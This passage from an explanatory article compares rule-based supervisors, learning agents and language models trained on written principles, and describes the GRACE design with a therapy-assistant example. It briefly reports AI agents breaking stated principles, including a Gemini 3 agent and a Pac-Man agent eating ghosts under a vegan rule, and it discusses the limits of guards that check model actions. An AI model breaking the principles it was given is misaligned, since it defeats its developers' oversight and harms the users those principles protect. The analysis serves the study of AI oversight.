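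Graded norms suit speeds and distances. In a simulation of four agents with crossing paths, near-collisions fell from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Separate rules for each agent barely helped, because the danger came from the agents' combined movements. Batzorig and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other supervisors. They also assume that someone can supply a function measuring how far each norm is satisfied, which is much harder for a norm against breaking confidences than for a speed limit.

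### Written principles for language models

Developers of language models also write down principles, though they use them differently. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions mainly by who gives them, with OpenAI first, then the business that builds a product on the model, then the user. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and relies on the model to use judgment. It also contains a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties.

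These documents are explicit and top-down in origin, and some of their features address problems that earlier machines had. Anthropic's hard constraints restrict only Claude's own actions, so Claude can satisfy all of them at once by refusing. Pac-Man didn't have that option when the ghosts trapped him. A care robot with a duty to report dangerous missed doses doesn't have it either, because doing nothing would break that duty.

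A trained model, however, interprets the principles itself, and no theorem prover derives its verdicts from them. In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its answers in the light of written principles, and then learns from the results. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that this relies on opaque neural reasoning with no transparent justification. The arrangements differ in which earlier difficulties they reduce:

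| Difficulty | Supervisor with fixed rules | Agent that learns reasons | Model trained on written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting duties | Follows stated priorities or counts broken rules | Follows priorities learned from corrections | Weighs the principles itself |
| Linking words to situations | Needs hand-written definitions | Needs networks trained for each duty | Uses broad knowledge from training |
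| Finding relevant facts | Checks a fixed list | Can add reasons after a correction | Selects facts itself, but may miss some |
| Changing a rule | Edit the rule | Correct the agent, and sometimes retrain it | Usually retrain the model |
| Checking compliance | Inspect derivations and test behaviour | Inspect derivations and test behaviour | Test behaviour |

A model can understand a principle and still break it, as the Gemini 3 agent did, so developers have to estimate compliance by testing. Test results with no violations can mislead them, because a model that breaks a principle in 0.3% of conversations still has about a one in 20 chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. Over a million similar conversations, it would break the principle about 3,000 times. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an earlier version of the ghost-chasing Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 100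 games under the vegan rule, while the later version ate about 43 in 1,000 games. The Pac-Man researchers could at least prove which situations left no permitted move, but nobody can list every possible conversation to produce a similar proof.

### A supervisor around a language model

Jahn and colleagues propose combining the two approaches in a design called GRACE, which extends Dargasz's work to other kinds of agent, including language models. A moral module uses default rules to determine which types of action are permissible, the language model selects an action within those limits, and a guard checks that action before the system carries it out.

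In one example, a therapy assistant has a rule to protect private information. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module applies the rule and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser then corrects the module so that a foreseeable risk of harm is a reason to report and outranks privacy.

In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. Another rule requires it to follow patients' wishes, and nobody has ranked that rule against the one about reporting harm. The moral module therefore permits either course and leaves the choice to the language model, which may estimate how serious the risk is and whether intervening would work. The logic has narrowed the options, but the most difficult judgment is still made by the language model, the component whose reasoning is hardest to check.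 The adviser could add a ranking, but in this example only after the assistant has acted.

Jahn and colleagues cite early implementations but report no measurements for the therapy assistant. When the assistant proposes a telephone call, their guard can easily check whether the number belongs to an emergency service. But a therapy assistant mostly writes text, which can reveal where a patient is without naming the place. To detect this, the guard would probably need another trained model to interpret the text.
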